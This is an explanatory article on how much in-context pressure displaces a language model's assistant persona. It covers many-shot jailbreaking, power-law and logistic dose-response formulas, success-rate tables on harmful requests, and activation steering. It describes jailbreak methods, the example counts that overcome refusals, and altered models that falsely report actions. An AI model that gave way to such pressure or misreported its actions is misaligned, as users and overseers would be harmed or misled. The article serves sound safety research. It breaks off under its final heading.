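# How much in-context pressure it takes to displace a language model's assistant persona

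## The assistant persona and how its displacement is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text one token at a time. (A token is a word or part of one, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) Users usually meet the same character, called the assistant persona, which is polite, helpful, unwilling to assist with crimes, and open about being an AI. Developers train this persona into the model, but text in the prompt can displace it. That text can be a long run of bad examples, an instruction to play someone else, or a conversation that pushes in the same direction turn after turn. Researchers measure how much text this takes by plotting the amount given against its effect, as pharmacologists do with drugs.

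### Many voices and one default

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of books, web pages, code and forum threads. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which has no fixed character. It continues whatever text it is given, whether a legal brief or a forum quarrel. To do this well, it has to keep track of what the people in the text know and want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story in which a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible next sentence depends on his motives as much as on hers. They liken the base model to an author and call the characters it can write personas.

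A base model can serve as a rough assistant without any change to its weights, the numbers set by training. A developer writes a prompt formatted as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", starts it with example conversations in which the Assistant behaves well, and has the model write the Assistant's next line. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt from 2021 with fourteen such conversations. The model gives a helpful answer because that is the most likely continuation of such a document.

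After post-training, the model responds as the assistant by default, without needing the examples. Developers train it on dialogues, adjusting its weights to make helpful, accurate and harmless replies more probable. They have it imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and reward its better attempts (reinforcement learning). In Marks and colleagues' view, the model can still produce other characters, and the assistant is one that post-training has refined and made more prominent. They are unsure how fully this explains AI assistants.

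In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three openly available models play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the internal values a network computes as it processes text. The dimension along which the roles differed most ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant sat 3% of the way in from the end with reviewers and consultants. When the team ran the same texts through the base version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly identical dimensions. This is good evidence that the model organized characters this way before post-training. However, the post-trained model had written the texts, so the test shows how the base model represents such characters, not how readily it would produce them.

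The weights stay fixed during a conversation, but every prediction depends on all the text in the context window, which is the text the model can take in at once, so a prompt can make the model adopt a different persona. If fourteen exchanges with a helpful Assistant make a helpful reply likely, a hundred exchanges with an abusive one make an abusive reply likely unless post-training outweighs them. This is an example of in-context learning, which *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) defines as learning from demonstrations in the prompt without updating the model's parameters. Each demonstration is a shot, usually a question with an answer attributed to the assistant. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a long prompt with shots of bad behaviour so that the model continues the pattern. It became practical when context windows grew during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens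 to as many as 10 million.

### Dose and response

Displacement of the assistant persona can be described in the terms pharmacologists use for drugs, with the amount of in-context pressure as the dose and the measured departure from the persona as the response. Plotting a drug's effect against its dose usually gives an S-shaped curve, which can be described by a few quantities. The baseline is the effect with no drug, and the threshold is the smallest dose with a detectable effect. The ceiling is the largest effect the drug can have, and the half-maximal dose produces half of it. The slope is how steeply the effect rises around the half-maximal dose.

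In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave small open models up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with an unpleasant personality. As the number of examples grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The rise was usually steepest near a probability of 0.5. On a question with two possible answers, this is the crossing point, where the matching answer becomes as likely as the default one.

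Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, borrows terms from pharmacology to describe experiments on text loops, not assistant personas. A model, mostly OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, continues its own output for thirty steps, and the experimenter inserts between 5 and 400 tokens at one step. The final text is then assigned to one of a few groups of similar endings. In loops that keep adding to a transcript, inserting about 40 tokens was enough for half of the runs to end in a different group from an undisturbed run, and the share levelled off near 67%. However, two undisturbed runs of the same prompt ended in different groups about 35% of the time, because models pick words with some randomness. The largest effect above that baseline was 32 percentage points.

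The same experiments show that "half-maximal" is ambiguous. Kaplanski uses the dose at which the effect crosses 50%, which here is close to the dose at the midpoint between baseline and ceiling (51%). A curve with a ceiling of 40% would still have a half-maximal dose by the midpoint definition, but it would never cross 50%.

The dose needed also depends on whether the displacement has to last. Kaplanski used a second, stricter count that included only the runs that the inserted text knocked out of their group and that were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept its full history, this count reached 50% at about 400 tokens, ten times the dose needed for half the runs just to end differently. When the loop kept only its most recent 12,000 characters, the count reached no more than about 36% at that dose, because the inserted text had usually dropped out of the context window by the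 end of the run.

### The persona as a basin

Many researchers picture a persona as a basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. An attractor is a state or repeating pattern that a system settles into, and its basin is the set of all states from which the system ends up there. For example, a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a small push, but a big enough push sends it over the rim and into a neighboring bowl.

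Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, apply this idea to the space of characters that Lu and colleagues mapped. A region counts as a basin to the extent that it is privileged, meaning that the model tends to converge on it, and sticky, meaning that the model is hard to move out of it. They consider the assistant the best-supported case. Another candidate is a malicious character that appears when developers fine-tune a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or dangerous medical advice. They call the evidence partial, and the main question is whether such regions have real boundaries. If characters vary continuously, there is no boundary to cross, and "basin" is only a name for the area around the default character. Lu and colleagues interpret their results as showing that post-training ties a model only loosely to the assistant's region.

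Even if the basins are real, measuring their depth requires choosing a unit of pressure. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of self-maintaining patterns in a simulated world called Lenia, notes that disturbing a system in one way reveals only one slice of its basin. A full account would need every disturbance that the system can survive. With language models, the problem arises in practice when experimenters use activation steering, which changes a model's character by adding a chosen direction to its activations at some strength. *Persona Dosing* (2026) points out that the strength setting has no behavioural meaning of its own, since the same number can bring out a trait to different degrees in different models. It therefore measures a dose–response curve for each model first and uses the curve to choose the setting.

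Measurements of pressure from text also need to specify the kind of text. Kaplanski states the height of a basin's rim in injected tokens, which at least makes the claim testable. But a model could take hundreds of examples to displace and still give way to one sentence that assigns it a role, because the two kinds of text push it out of the basin in different directions. Similarly, a model that is harder than another to displace with examples may not be harder to displace in conversation.

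### Units of dose

Researchers count doses in examples, tokens or turns, or else they give a single instruction.

Examples are the natural unit for measuring many-shot prompts, but they vary in size. A personality question with a one-word answer takes a line or two, while the harmful requests that Anil and colleagues used came with long replies, and the prompts ran to nearly 70,000 tokens.

Prompts of every kind can be measured in tokens, but prompts of equal length can differ in their effect. In Kaplanski's full-history loops, large doses of varied passages left 74% to 79% of runs lastingly outside their starting group, compared with 54% to 58% when the same amount of text came from repeating a passage. This limits the comparison with drug doses, since every milligram of a drug is alike, while a thousand tokens can move the model towards a villain, move it back towards the assistant or have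 no effect, depending on what they say.

Turns are a suitable unit for measuring pressure in conversations. Lu and colleagues, for instance, simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Each turn includes the model's reply as well as the user's message, and that reply stays in the context and affects what follows, so the experimenter controls only part of the pressure.

There is no obvious way to measure the strength of an instruction to take on a character, since a longer instruction isn't necessarily a stronger one. Experimenters can instead compare prompts that differ in a single detail. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses pairs of persona descriptions that are identical except for one attribute, such as tolerance for risk, and measures how far the model's preference between two fixed answers shifts.

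### Measures of response

The most familiar measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model gave the unwanted response. The judge can be a person, but for thousands of replies it is nearly always another model. Lu and colleagues checked their judge against a human on 200 replies and found 91.6% agreement. The rate is easy to understand and close to what matters in practice, but it depends heavily on the judge's criteria. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes a reply that stated a refusal but still gave operational guidance. A judge that checked for refusal wording would have classified it as safe. Models with the same rate can also behave differently. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) examined models that researchers had altered to comply with harmful requests, and found that some generated false reports of actions they had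 no means of performing.

Adding a check that doesn't need a judge makes a test less dependent on the judge. *ContextEcho* (2026), a test of persona drift in long coding sessions, uses a model to score answers to probing questions and separately counts violations of a simple output-format rule, which a short program can verify. Breaking a format rule is different from losing a persona, so the count supports the scores but could not replace them.

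Success rates are also blind at low doses. Suppose that one prompt makes a harmful answer a one-in-a-million event and a longer prompt makes it one in a thousand. The longer prompt has raised the probability a thousandfold, yet an experimenter who samples 200 replies to each will most likely see no harmful answer in either batch. Anil and colleagues therefore read the probabilities directly. They fix an unwanted answer in advance and compute its negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer:

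NLL = E[ −log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*) ]

Here q₁, a₁ up to qₙ, aₙ are the n example questions and answers in the prompt, q\* is the final question, a\* is the fixed unwanted answer, and E is the average over many such sets. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a million gives an NLL of 13.8, one in a thousand gives 6.9, and certainty gives 0. The NLL changes measurably long before any harmful reply appears in a sample.

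NLL measures the probability of a particular answer and misses similar answers in other words. The probability of a long answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so it is tiny even when the model is sure to give an answer of that kind. In one test with insulting replies on Claude 2.0, the NLL stayed above 100, which is a probability below one in 10⁴³, yet with enough examples the model insulted users almost every time in its own words. Changes in NLL are therefore more informative than its absolute level, which is a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves. The changes can mislead too. Anil and colleagues saw the NLL of harmless answers rise during one round of reinforcement learning, which they think was probably because the model's phrasing had moved away from the wording of the test answers.

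Questions with one-word answers avoid most of this trouble. Bigelow and colleagues used personality tests in which the model is asked whether it would say a given statement, and they measured the probability of "Yes" or "No". Each set has 1,000 questions. "Yes" fits the unwanted personality for half of them and "No" fits it for the other half, so a general tendency to agree is not mistaken for a change of personality. These probabilities are often easier to handle as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the answer in question. Log-odds are 0 at even chances and have no upper or lower limit. A rise from 0.1% to 1% and a rise from 50% to 91% are the same size on this scale, about 2.3, although only the second would be noticeable in a success rate. The method is narrow, because a model that answers "Yes" to a ruthless statement has only described itself and has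 not yet done anything ruthless. Comparing two tokens also misses the answer an assistant might prefer, that as an AI it has no such ambitions.

Researchers can also measure displacement from a model's activations instead of its words. The Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues is the direction in activation space from the average of many played roles to the default assistant. A model's position along it gives a running measure of how assistant-like the current persona is. This measure can detect a shift before any harmful request arrives. The position during one reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn at between 0.39 and 0.52, which leaves roughly three quarters or more of the variation unexplained. The measure requires access to a model's internals. Lu and colleagues tested it on three open models, none of them at the frontier, and they doubt that a single linear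 direction fully captures the assistant persona.

The scale also doesn't carry over intact from one language to another. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares assistant directions computed in different languages by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Similarity to English was 0.918 for languages with plentiful training data and 0.713 for those with little. In languages with little training data, the gap between the assistant and the contrasting roles was also about half as wide, so a shift of the same length is a larger departure from the assistant persona.

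Any measure of displacement needs controls. *DRIFTLENS* (2026), which studies how remembered facts about a user disturb a model's reasoning, sets a good standard by including meaningless filler, which should produce no drift, and major life events, which should produce a lot. If a measure changes in response to filler, it is detecting something other than the pressure.

Many of these figures come from old models. Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0 and other models from 2023. Bigelow and colleagues reproduced their many-shot result in 2026, but on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The general shape of the curve has held up better than the specific numbers.

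### Compliance and change of character

A model can give a harmful answer without leaving the assistant persona. The surveillance case is one example. Another is when attackers use automated search to find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues doubt that such a string brings on a different character. They think the model is still simulating the assistant, but badly, as an author might write a familiar character while drunk.

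Distance from the assistant persona makes harm possible, but a model can also leave the persona without harming anyone. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen 3 32B away from the assistant end, the model, which had been instructed to act as an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo. It had dropped the assistant's identity, but its answer was harmless. In another of their tests, the roles of angel and demon lay about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

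Role-play also makes displacement harder to detect, because a model that is only playing a villain might sound as sinister in small talk as one that has taken on the character more deeply. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the same character more deeply does not.

A success rate for harmful answers cannot distinguish compliance from a change of character, and neither can the NLL of a harmful answer. Personality questions come closer to doing so because they are about character in general. But if the examples in the prompt are questions of the same type, a model may only be continuing a pattern of answers. Showing that the change went further would require a different kind of question, one that the examples did not cover.

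Questions about identity measure displacement more directly. Lu and colleagues used a judge to give each reply in a role one of three labels: the model fully plays the role and never mentions being an AI, it shows traits of the role but still identifies as an AI, or it does not take on the role. Beckmann and Butlin asked Qwen 3 32B "who are you?" ten times after a long conversation that had led it to claim consciousness, and each time it called itself a ghost in the machine. They then edited the activations stored from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant, and it answered "language model" all ten times. They also asked twelve other questions, on topics such as inner experience and safety, to check whether more than the name had changed. The average score fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 for the assistant to 9 for the other character.

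When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning can show which route it took. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels passages in such traces and distinguishes adopting another identity from, for example, interpreting the user's intentions charitably. Position on the Assistant Axis also helps, but only when combined with a judge of harm, as the angel and demon cases show. The many-shot curves for weapons and disinformation requests show how many examples it took for Claude 2.0 to comply. They include no identity check, so they do not show whether the model was still speaking as the assistant when it complied.

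## Many examples in one prompt: the power law

Many-shot jailbreaking is a good place to start because examples are the easiest kind of in-context pressure to count. Before 2024, researchers had tried the method with only a handful of examples. Anil and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, used up to 256. They found that the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of an unwanted answer falls steadily as the number of examples grows, following a power law. They tested models from 2023, so their success rates are out of date, but later researchers still compare their own formulas with theirs.

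### The experiment

The team presented the examples as an invented conversation. Prompts of different lengths ended with the same final questions, so a difference in results between 16 and 64 examples could not be due to easier final questions. In most tests, the final question came from the same pool as the examples.

The team tested three kinds of behaviour: help with malicious requests, answers that fit a malevolent personality, and insults. For the malicious requests, they generated about 10,000 questions that break the usage policies of large AI companies. Claude 2.0 was prompted to judge whether each reply was a refusal, and it was right on about 98% of 2,000 hand-labelled cases. The personality questions have yes-or-no answers and cover psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, the belief that the ends justify the means, and the wish to acquire resources.

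For the insults, the team paired 568 ordinary questions, on topics such as Cantonese opera or buying a guitar, with abusive replies. An assistant has no reason to refuse such questions, so an insulting reply is a change of manner. This task therefore comes closer to measuring a change of character than the malicious requests do.

A few examples did almost nothing on the malicious requests. Anil and colleagues sum up the results for Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 examples and a consistent effect at 256. The rates they list in full stop at 205 examples. These are the shares of replies that the judge classed as harmful:

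| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

All the entries are multiples of 1/256, so 0.4% presumably stands for a single reply, and the first two rows are hard to tell from zero. "Consistent" is a generous word for the violent and hateful requests, most of which Claude 2.0 still refused at 205 examples. But the rates were still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, and the team saw no plateau. (Discrimination gained only three points over the last step, so it may have been close to one.)

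The other two tasks took fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, and more than 90% of the time after 256. On the personality questions, all five models the team tested gave unwanted answers nearly 100% of the time after about 128 examples. These were Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, from four developers. The team left out Google's models because it could not get the probabilities it needed from them.

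The number of examples needed to displace Claude 2.0 depended on the type of content. Insults reached a rate of one half at about 8 examples and deception at about 128, but violent content had not reached it at 205.

A separate part of the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks. With 128 examples in the prompt, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the 200 standard requests. The best attack that HarmBench's makers had tried on that model reached 2%. The 31% may be an underestimate, because the categories with the lowest rates also had the fewest examples available. Anil and colleagues call this an unofficial replication. It guards against a bug in the code or a quirk in the first set of questions, but the same group ran it on the same model.

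### The formula

Success rates near zero, like those at the top of the table, give a curve-fitter little to work with, so Anil and colleagues fitted the NLL instead. On all three kinds of task it followed the same formula:

NLL(n) = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and C, α and K are constants fitted to the data.

K is the lower limit that the NLL approaches as the number of examples grows. For a one-word answer, the maximum probability on the dose–response curve is therefore e^(−K). The probability can approach 100% if K is 0, but can't exceed 61% if K is 0.5.

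C is how far the NLL is above that floor when the prompt contains one example. It is large when the unwanted answer starts out very unlikely.

The exponent α sets how quickly the NLL falls toward its floor as n grows. Each doubling of n multiplies the part of the NLL above the floor by 2^(−α), which halves it if α is 1 and cuts it by about 29% if α is 0.5.

When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives

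log NLL = log C − α·log n

On logarithmic axes, this equation gives a straight line with slope −α and height log C at one example, so a researcher can read both constants off the plot. A positive K makes the line bend and level out. The lines for the four categories of malicious request had similar slopes, even though the content was very different.

The formula has no value at n = 0, so it cannot describe a prompt without examples, which is the most common kind. Anil and colleagues tried a variant that fixes this, and later researchers' logistic and Bayesian formulas do not have the problem.

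The lines in the published plots are very straight, partly because of the method. When a model reads a prompt with 128 examples, a single pass gives an NLL for every answer, conditional on the examples before it, and the team used this to save computation. Neighbouring points on a curve therefore come largely from the same text and vary together more than independent measurements would. The team also published no error bars, arguing that trends across many datasets were worth more than precise results on one. The plots are good evidence of a steady decline but weaker evidence for this exact formula.

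Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples needed to bring the NLL down to a target T:

n = (C / (T − K))^(1/α)

The target has to lie above K. If it doesn't, no number of examples is enough, however long the context window.

### How a straight line becomes a threshold

Suppose, for illustration, that the unwanted answer is one word and that C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. The NLL is then 8/√n, so it halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

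| Examples | NLL | Probability of the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

The five NLL values lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no sudden change at any point. Going from 1 example to 4 makes the unwanted answer about 55 times as likely, but someone who samples 50 replies at 4 examples will probably see one bad answer or none. At 64 examples, the success rate is 37%. An experimenter who recorded only success rates might conclude that the model's behavior barely changed until the prompt reached some critical number of examples, then changed abruptly.

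The formula also fixes where the rise is steepest. With K at 0, the probability is e^(−NLL), and its rate of increase with the logarithm of n is α·NLL·e^(−NLL). That expression peaks where the NLL is 1, at a probability of about 37%. Around that point, doubling the number of examples adds about 13 percentage points if α is 0.5 and about 25 if α is 1. A larger exponent therefore makes for a more abrupt threshold. (Bigelow and colleagues found the steepest rise nearer to 50%, as a logistic curve would have it.)

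In the illustration, the unwanted answer becomes more likely than not at about 133 examples but doesn't reach 90% probability until about 5,800. The real personality curves fell much faster. For a model with C = 8 and K = 0 to reach 99% at 128 examples, α would have to be about 1.4.

Now suppose post-training makes the unwanted answer less likely from the start and C doubles to 16. Reaching an NLL of 1 then takes 256 examples instead of 64, and every other target also needs four times as many. In general, doubling C multiplies the required number by 2^(1/α), which is 2 when α is 1 and 16 when α is 0.25. Halving α from 0.5 to 0.25 has a bigger effect in this case. With C back at 8, an NLL of 1 takes 4,096 examples.

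Whether a fourfold increase in the number of examples needed protects a model depends on the size of its context window. The longest prompts of malicious requests ran to nearly 70,000 tokens, so four times as many examples would take about 280,000, which already fitted into the longest context windows of the time. This is why Anil and colleagues wanted defences that lower the exponent or raise K, but the training they tried mostly raised the intercept.

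Real NLL curves are harder to convert into success rates than the one in the illustration, because each point averages over many questions. Suppose a model gives the unwanted answer to one question with 90% probability and to another with 0.1% probability. The average probability is 45%, but the average NLL corresponds to a probability of only 3%, because averaging logarithms gives the geometric mean. If the model starts giving the unwanted answer to some questions long before others, the success rate will be much higher than the NLL curve suggests.

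The NLL of long answers stays high even when a model misbehaves almost every time, so the target NLL has to be found by experiment. A researcher can measure the NLL at which sampled replies start to turn harmful, then use the formula to forecast how many examples it takes to reach that value. The forecast depends on the assumption that replies start to turn harmful at the same NLL in longer prompts.

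### The link to in-context learning

Anil and colleagues think that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning from bad examples, and that post-training doesn't stop this learning. If so, developers may find it hard to prevent many-shot jailbreaking without damaging a model's ability to learn from useful examples.

Their main evidence is that harmless tasks follow the same kind of law. They measured the NLL of the right answer on six public question sets covering logic, trivia, common sense, ambiguous pronouns, popular misconceptions, and telling true claims from false ones. On each set, the NLL fell roughly as a power law in the number of examples. They also cite earlier work in which a model's error in predicting ordinary text fell as a power law in the amount of preceding text.

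The comparison is looser than it could have been because both the task and the model changed. The harmless tasks used the base model from which Anthropic trained Claude 2.0, while the jailbreaking curves for Claude came from the finished assistant. The two sets of curves share a general shape, and the argument doesn't depend on their having the same exponents.

The other piece of evidence is a mathematical model of how a network might learn from examples. It builds on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, which is enough to continue a repeated sequence. The simplified model extends this idea to whole examples, in three steps:

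1. The early layers of the network condense each example into a summary, stored at the example's last token.
2. A single attention head averages the summaries, giving each the same weight.
3. The remaining layers answer the final question using that average, and have no other access to the examples.

Call the summaries v₁ to vₙ and their average hₙ. If the examples are random draws from a large pool, hₙ approaches the average of the whole pool, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The probability of the unwanted answer depends smoothly on hₙ. Small errors in opposite directions cancel out on average, so the first effect that survives depends on the square of the error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The average probability is therefore

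P(n) ≈ P(∞) + c/n

where c depends on how much the examples vary and on how sharply the network responds to changes in hₙ. As long as P(∞) is above zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate. That is a power law with α = 1. A second route gives the same exponent. The attention head always spends some of its attention on the token that opens the text, and this share also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as examples accumulate.

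The derivation shows that a very simple mechanism can produce a power law, but not that Claude contains such a mechanism. Anil and colleagues left that test to others. The derivation also yields only an exponent of 1, whereas the measured exponents differed between models of different sizes. Finally, it describes the last part of the curve, where the probability is already close to its limit, but the earlier part, where the unwanted answer goes from rare to common, matters most for displacement.

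The equal weighting in the second step is also doubtful, because it implies that the order of the examples makes no difference. In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in different orders. Gemma 4 31B complied with harmful requests 35 percentage points more often when the harmful examples came last than when they came first.

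Different processes can produce nearly the same curve, so even perfect fits would not prove a shared mechanism. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas to many-shot results from seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The power law had an average error of 0.168 on their scale, compared with 0.160 for the best of the other three, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. A more direct test for a shared mechanism would be to disable the parts of a network that carry out in-context learning and see whether many-shot jailbreaking disappears too.

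In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that success rates sometimes fell as they added examples, and that harmless examples or meaningless filler could work as well as harmful examples in prompts of the same length. These results fit poorly with the in-context learning account, partly because a model cannot learn to misbehave from filler. However, the main experiments also put a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt, so they measured two kinds of pressure at once. The findings suggest that length alone can weaken refusals, which would add to the effect of the examples without replacing it.

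### Later models

The closest replication is *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025). Panickssery also worked on the original study. They measured the NLL of unwanted answers in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, and again found a power law. Their prompts were limited to 8,192 tokens, enough for at most 48 examples, so they tested the law over a shorter range.

They also had two other models judge sampled replies to 100 questions. With no examples, 2% of the replies on the insults task were inappropriate. The share rose to 42% with 4 examples and to 96% or 97%, depending on the judge, with 48. Claude 2.0 responded to a similar number of examples, passing 50% at about 8. On one set of harmful requests, 4 examples made no clear difference, but 48 raised the share from between 5% and 8% with no examples to about 45%.

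Bigelow and colleagues extended their replication on Llama 3.1 8B to two other small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose personality questions on which they expected a model to go from rarely giving the unwanted answer to nearly always giving it within 128 examples. Their results are therefore useful for studying the shape of a complete curve, but not a fair sample of how easily examples change a model's answers. Arora and colleagues used a wider range of tasks, but their fits don't cover the longest prompts because they discarded the last tenth of each model's context window, where many models deteriorated.

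Tests of newer models measure success rates instead of NLL. Dai and Patel gave four open models between 4 and 128 examples, mixing harmful and harmless ones in different proportions, and tested them on 1,404 harmful requests. Two of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, belong to families released in 2025, and Gemma 4 31B came out in 2026. The fourth was Llama 3.1 8B again. Dai and Patel counted any reply that was not a refusal as compliance, which is a looser standard than requiring the reply to be judged harmful.

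Many-shot prompts still work on some of these models. Gemma 4 31B complied with 22% of the requests when the prompt contained no examples, and with 68% when it contained 16 harmless examples followed by 48 harmful ones. OLMo 3.1 32B and Llama 3.1 8B also complied more often as the share of harmful examples rose.

Adding examples hardly changed how often GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied. It complied with 10% of the requests when the prompt had no examples, and its rate stayed low at every number of examples tested, up to 128. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it to resist prompts of this kind. Its low rate is the clearest sign that the 2023 results do not apply to every later model.

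None of these studies fits the power law to NLL measurements from a model released in 2025 or 2026, so the evidence for it comes from models released in 2023 and 2024. Without NLL measurements for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate alone can't distinguish between two very different changes to the curve.

Two imaginary models both have K = 0 and a one-word unwanted answer. The first has a C ten times as large as in the earlier illustration (C = 80, α = 0.5), and the second has an exponent a tenth as large (C = 8, α = 0.05). At 128 examples, both give the unwanted answer less than 0.2% of the time, so a few hundred replies would be too few to tell them apart. At 12,800 examples, the first would give it 49% of the time and the second less than 1%. The weights of GPT-OSS-20B are public, so researchers could measure its NLL directly and see which of the two it resembles.

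## Predicting the crossing point: logistic and Bayesian formulas

The power law is undefined for a prompt with no examples, which is where any displacement begins. Bigelow and colleagues fitted a formula that starts from zero examples and gives the crossing point directly. Arora and colleagues had earlier derived a similar formula from Bayes' theorem and compared it with the power law. Both teams describe a language model as if it were weighing evidence about which behaviour fits the text. Researchers dispute whether anything like this happens inside the network, but the formulas can predict well or badly whether or not it does.

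### The log-odds formula

Suppose that each answer comes either from a target persona, such as a ruthless schemer, or from the model's default behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the target persona after N examples are the odds before any examples multiplied by a likelihood ratio. This ratio measures how much better the target persona accounts for the examples than the default does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

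log-odds after N examples = starting log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

The starting log-odds, written b, are the model's bias before it has read any examples. If post-training has made a persona unlikely, b is negative. For example, a bias of −4 corresponds to a probability of about 1.8%.

If every example carried the same weight, the second term would grow in proportion to N. Earlier measurements suggested that later examples count for less, so Bigelow and colleagues borrowed the power law that Anil and colleagues had found. They let the nth example contribute an amount proportional to n^(−α) and added up the contributions of all N examples. The total is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). With β written for 1 − α, and γ for the constant in front, the formula is

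log-odds(N) = b + γ·N^β

or, as a probability,

p(N) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b − γ·N^β))

This is an S-shaped logistic curve. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence from the examples, and β sets how quickly the contribution of each new example shrinks. If β is 1, every example adds the same amount. If β is 0.5, the first example adds γ and the sixteenth adds about an eighth of that.

The derivation is less rigorous than it looks. It needs an α below 1, because above 1 the contributions have a finite sum and the log-odds could never pass a fixed limit. Some personality curves may well fall faster than this condition allows. The derivation also assumes a power law for the NLL, but the resulting formula does not give one. The argument is a good reason to try the formula, but the formula still has to be tested against data.

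The two behaviours are equally likely when the log-odds are 0. Solving for N gives the crossing point:

N\* = (−b/γ)^(1/β)

Take γ = 1 and β = 0.5 as an illustration, with two different starting biases.

| Examples | Probability if b = −4 | Probability if b = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% |

Increasing the bias by 50% moves the crossing point from 16 examples to 36. If β were 0.25, the same increase would multiply the crossing point by about five.

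Cutting γ by a third would also move the crossing point from 16 to 36. So when the assistant persona is hard to displace, the crossing point alone can't show whether the persona in the examples started out very unlikely or each example had less effect. A measurement without any examples separates the two cases, because it depends only on b.

A persona that starts out less likely also takes over more abruptly when the number of examples is measured in doublings. Doubling the examples from 11 to 22 raises the persona's probability from 34% to 67% when b = −4, while doubling them from 25 to 50 raises it from 27% to 74% when b = −6. A tester who stops a little short of the crossing point therefore gets less warning when b = −6.

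### Steering as a sideways shift

The formula has separate terms for the starting bias and the evidence from the examples. If they are separate in the model too, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Bigelow and colleagues tried this with activation steering. They found a direction in the model's activations by subtracting its average activations for one kind of answer from those for the opposite kind. Then they added that direction, at various strengths, to a single layer while the model read prompts of different lengths.

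Their account treats steering as a change to the starting bias. A strength of m adds a fixed amount a·m to the log-odds, however many examples the prompt contains:

log-odds(N, m) = b + a·m + γ·N^β

N\*(m) = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/β)

Steering shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape if the horizontal axis shows N^β. Equal changes in steering move the crossing point by unequal numbers of examples. In the illustration with b = −4, steering that adds 1 to the log-odds moves the crossing point from 16 examples to 9. Subtracting 1 moves it to 25, and subtracting 2 moves it to 36. Adding 4 makes the persona as likely as the default with no examples. Steering strength can therefore be measured by the number of examples it replaces, a unit with some behavioural meaning.

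*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the constant shift. It shows that in a simplified network, steering reweights each token's probability by a factor that is exponential in the steering strength, so the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with the strength.

Real models follow the line only when steering is moderate. Llama 3.1 8B followed it for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on questions about psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on questions about nihilism. With much stronger steering, its answers drifted towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after very long prompts. Steering had no clear effect at any strength on phi-4-mini, another small model.

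### How well the formula predicted

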